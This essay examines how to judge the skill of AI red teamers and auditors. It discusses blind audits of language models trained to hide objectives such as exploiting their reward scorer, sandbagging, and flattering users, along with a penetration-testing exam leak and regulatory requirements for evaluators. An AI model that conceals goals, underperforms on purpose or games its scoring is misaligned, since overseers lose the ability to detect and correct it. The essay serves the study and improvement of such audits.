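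Whoever plants the faults may also introduce others by accident, and somebody has to remove them all before the system goes to customers.

### Planted faults in AI models

A programmer can plant a fault in ordinary software by changing a line of code. To plant one in an AI model, researchers have to train the model to misbehave in a particular way, usually while behaving normally the rest of the time. They then give the model to auditors who do not know what the fault is.

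Marks and colleagues ran such a blind test with human auditors in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then trained it further to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated found the objective. The result shows that skilled people can find a fault that a model has learned to hide. It is weak evidence of how often they would, because three successes in four are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 99%, and all four teams were tested on the same fault.

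The auditors also had little chance to make the opposite mistake of flagging a sound model, since the test did not include sound models designed to look suspicious. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included such models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They asked one team which of five models were hiding some of their ability. The team at first judged one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three sound models. In a second phase, with more access, it judged two correctly.

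If the test included no sound systems, a tester could get full marks by reporting a fault every time. If half the systems are faulty, a tester who finds 70% of the faults and wrongly flags 10% of the sound systems will be right in 88% of their fault reports. If the same tester wrongly flags 60% of the sound systems, only 54% of their reports will be right, and the developer will waste weeks on faults that do not exist.

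Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger collection, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. They used it to test an AI auditor instead of people. The auditor could make ten guesses after each investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation as successful if any guess was right.

The auditor's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the faulty behaviours. It averaged 51% on models that had learned them from written descriptions and had milder training in concealment, but 22% on models that had learned the same 14 behaviours from examples and had stronger training in concealment. An employer could therefore make a red teamer look more than twice as good by choosing an easier way to plant the behaviours.

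The kind of fault mattered even more. Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but identified a tendency to agree with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. A test with a single planted fault therefore mainly measures whether a person is good at finding that particular fault.

Nobody knows which of these planted faults is closest to a real one. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that theirs may be easier to find than faults that arise by themselves, because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of the model. Their models also kept any faults they had before this training. An auditor who reports one of those gets no credit for a real finding, so graders should review the answers marked wrong before judging the auditor incompetent.

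The employer must also make sure that the planted fault is present. *AuditBench* reports that its main models all showed the intended behaviour more strongly than an untrained model. But *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter check to 13 AuditBench models, using criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its answers to requests meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. If an employer used all 13 as a test, a red teamer who found 70% of the faults actually present would find about five and score 38%.

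Such tests are hard to repeat. Sheshadri and colleagues have published their models and training data, so candidates could study them beforehand, which rules the collection out as an entry test for people. New tests also take a lot of auditors' time. Taylor and colleagues allowed 160 hours of work on five models in the first phase of their main test. At that rate, a test with ten models would take one person eight working weeks. It is more practical to include a doctored model in a red teamer's ordinary contracts occasionally. This also makes the test blind, as when inspectors send disguised samples to laboratories.

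### Certificates for penetration testers

Penetration testers have an older solution. They take an exam once and show the certificate to every client. CREST, a non-profit body based in Britain, certifies individual testers and accredits the companies that employ them. Its certificates include one for testing infrastructure, such as networks and servers, and one for testing web applications.

In August 2020, documents about both examinations appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. They carried the branding of NCC Group, a large security company and CREST member. According to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*, some gave step-by-step guidance on the examinations, and one note mentioned a "clone of the app exam" that would help people pass the first time.

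CREST appointed an investigator from outside the security industry, who interviewed 22 people in confidence and reviewed NCC Group's training material. Muncaster reports in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* that 25 of about 400 files caused concern. Some were "brain dumps", in which candidates had written down what they remembered of the examination. CREST concluded that employees and candidates of NCC Group had broken its rules on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. It held the company "vicariously responsible" and imposed new requirements, but did not expel it.

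NCC Group (2021) stressed that the investigator had found no evidence that the company knew about or condoned the breaches, or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage. CREST considered the leaked material out of date but updated the examinations as a precaution. PortSwigger reported the company's position under the headline *Security consulting firm insists no student gained an unfair advantage*.

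The finding about candidates is a null result, so its value depends on how well the investigator could have detected an advantage. The breaches were at least six years old when the files appeared, and people who had benefited had little reason to say so. If CREST still had the scores, it could have compared the company's candidates with others who took the same examinations, before and after the notes began to circulate. A large jump in the company's relative scores would have been hard to explain without the notes, and the absence of a jump would have been better evidence than the interviews that candidates gained no advantage.

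The case also raised the question of who oversees CREST. Its chair in Britain was a director of NCC Group and took no part in the investigation, but the people on the panel that considered the report had been elected by CREST's member companies. CREST's president defended the process as independent and pointed out that every member pays the same fee, so CREST had no financial reason to favour a large one. Brian Honan, a security consultant whom Muncaster interviewed, argued that the industry has no way to hold certification bodies to account.

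For a developer hiring red teamers, the leak matters less than what the certificate covers. Skill at breaking into a web application may help someone test the software around a chatbot, but it is no evidence that they would notice a wrong drug dose in the chatbot's answer. A certificate also shows only that the holder passed, and to interpret a test that finds no faults, the developer needs to know what share of faults the holder usually finds.

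### What officials ask of evaluators and auditors

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, and its drafters expected it to cover five to 15 companies. Companies that sign must have qualified teams evaluate their models for serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

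The code lists three indications that an evaluator is qualified. One is a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk. Another is having developed a peer-reviewed or widely used method for evaluating that risk. The third is three years of work in a relevant field. Outside evaluators must also have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets.

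A person could have all of these credentials and still find few faults. Under the code, signatories should test their own staff's integrity from time to time, to guard against insiders who might steal or sabotage a model, but the section on evaluators' qualifications includes no comparable test of skill. The best defence of this approach is that no good test exists yet for many of the risks, so requiring one would leave nobody qualified to do the work.

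The code's rules on working conditions may do more to make a null result informative, because even an excellent red teamer with two days and only a public chat window would miss most faults. Evaluators should get enough time, normally at least 20 business days, and suitable access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A company may not record or analyse an outside evaluator's tests without permission, which makes it harder for the company to prepare the model for those tests.

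The company appoints the outside evaluators and may rely on their own statement that they have enough staff. If it searches early and finds nobody qualified, for example after advertising for 20 business days, it can proceed without them. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company also does not need outside evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe.

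In the United States, six companies agreed on 3 December 2026 to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that the auditors are to "monitor model safety". Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the underlying accord is not binding.

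It is unclear who will vouch for these auditors. The companies are hiring the auditors themselves and have less than a month to do so. The deadline for agreeing on standards for safety controls is not until January, so the companies may have to choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. A company that wanted a clean report could, without dishonesty, pick a firm that has an impressive staff list but rarely finds problems.

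Planted faults could help here if somebody other than the client chose them. A company that tests its own auditor is tempted to plant easy faults, which make both the auditor and the client look good, just as an examination board is tempted to choose easy seeds. Each of the six companies could instead prepare one model with planted faults and one sound model for another company's auditor. The task force could then publish how many faults each auditor found and how many sound models it wrongly flagged.
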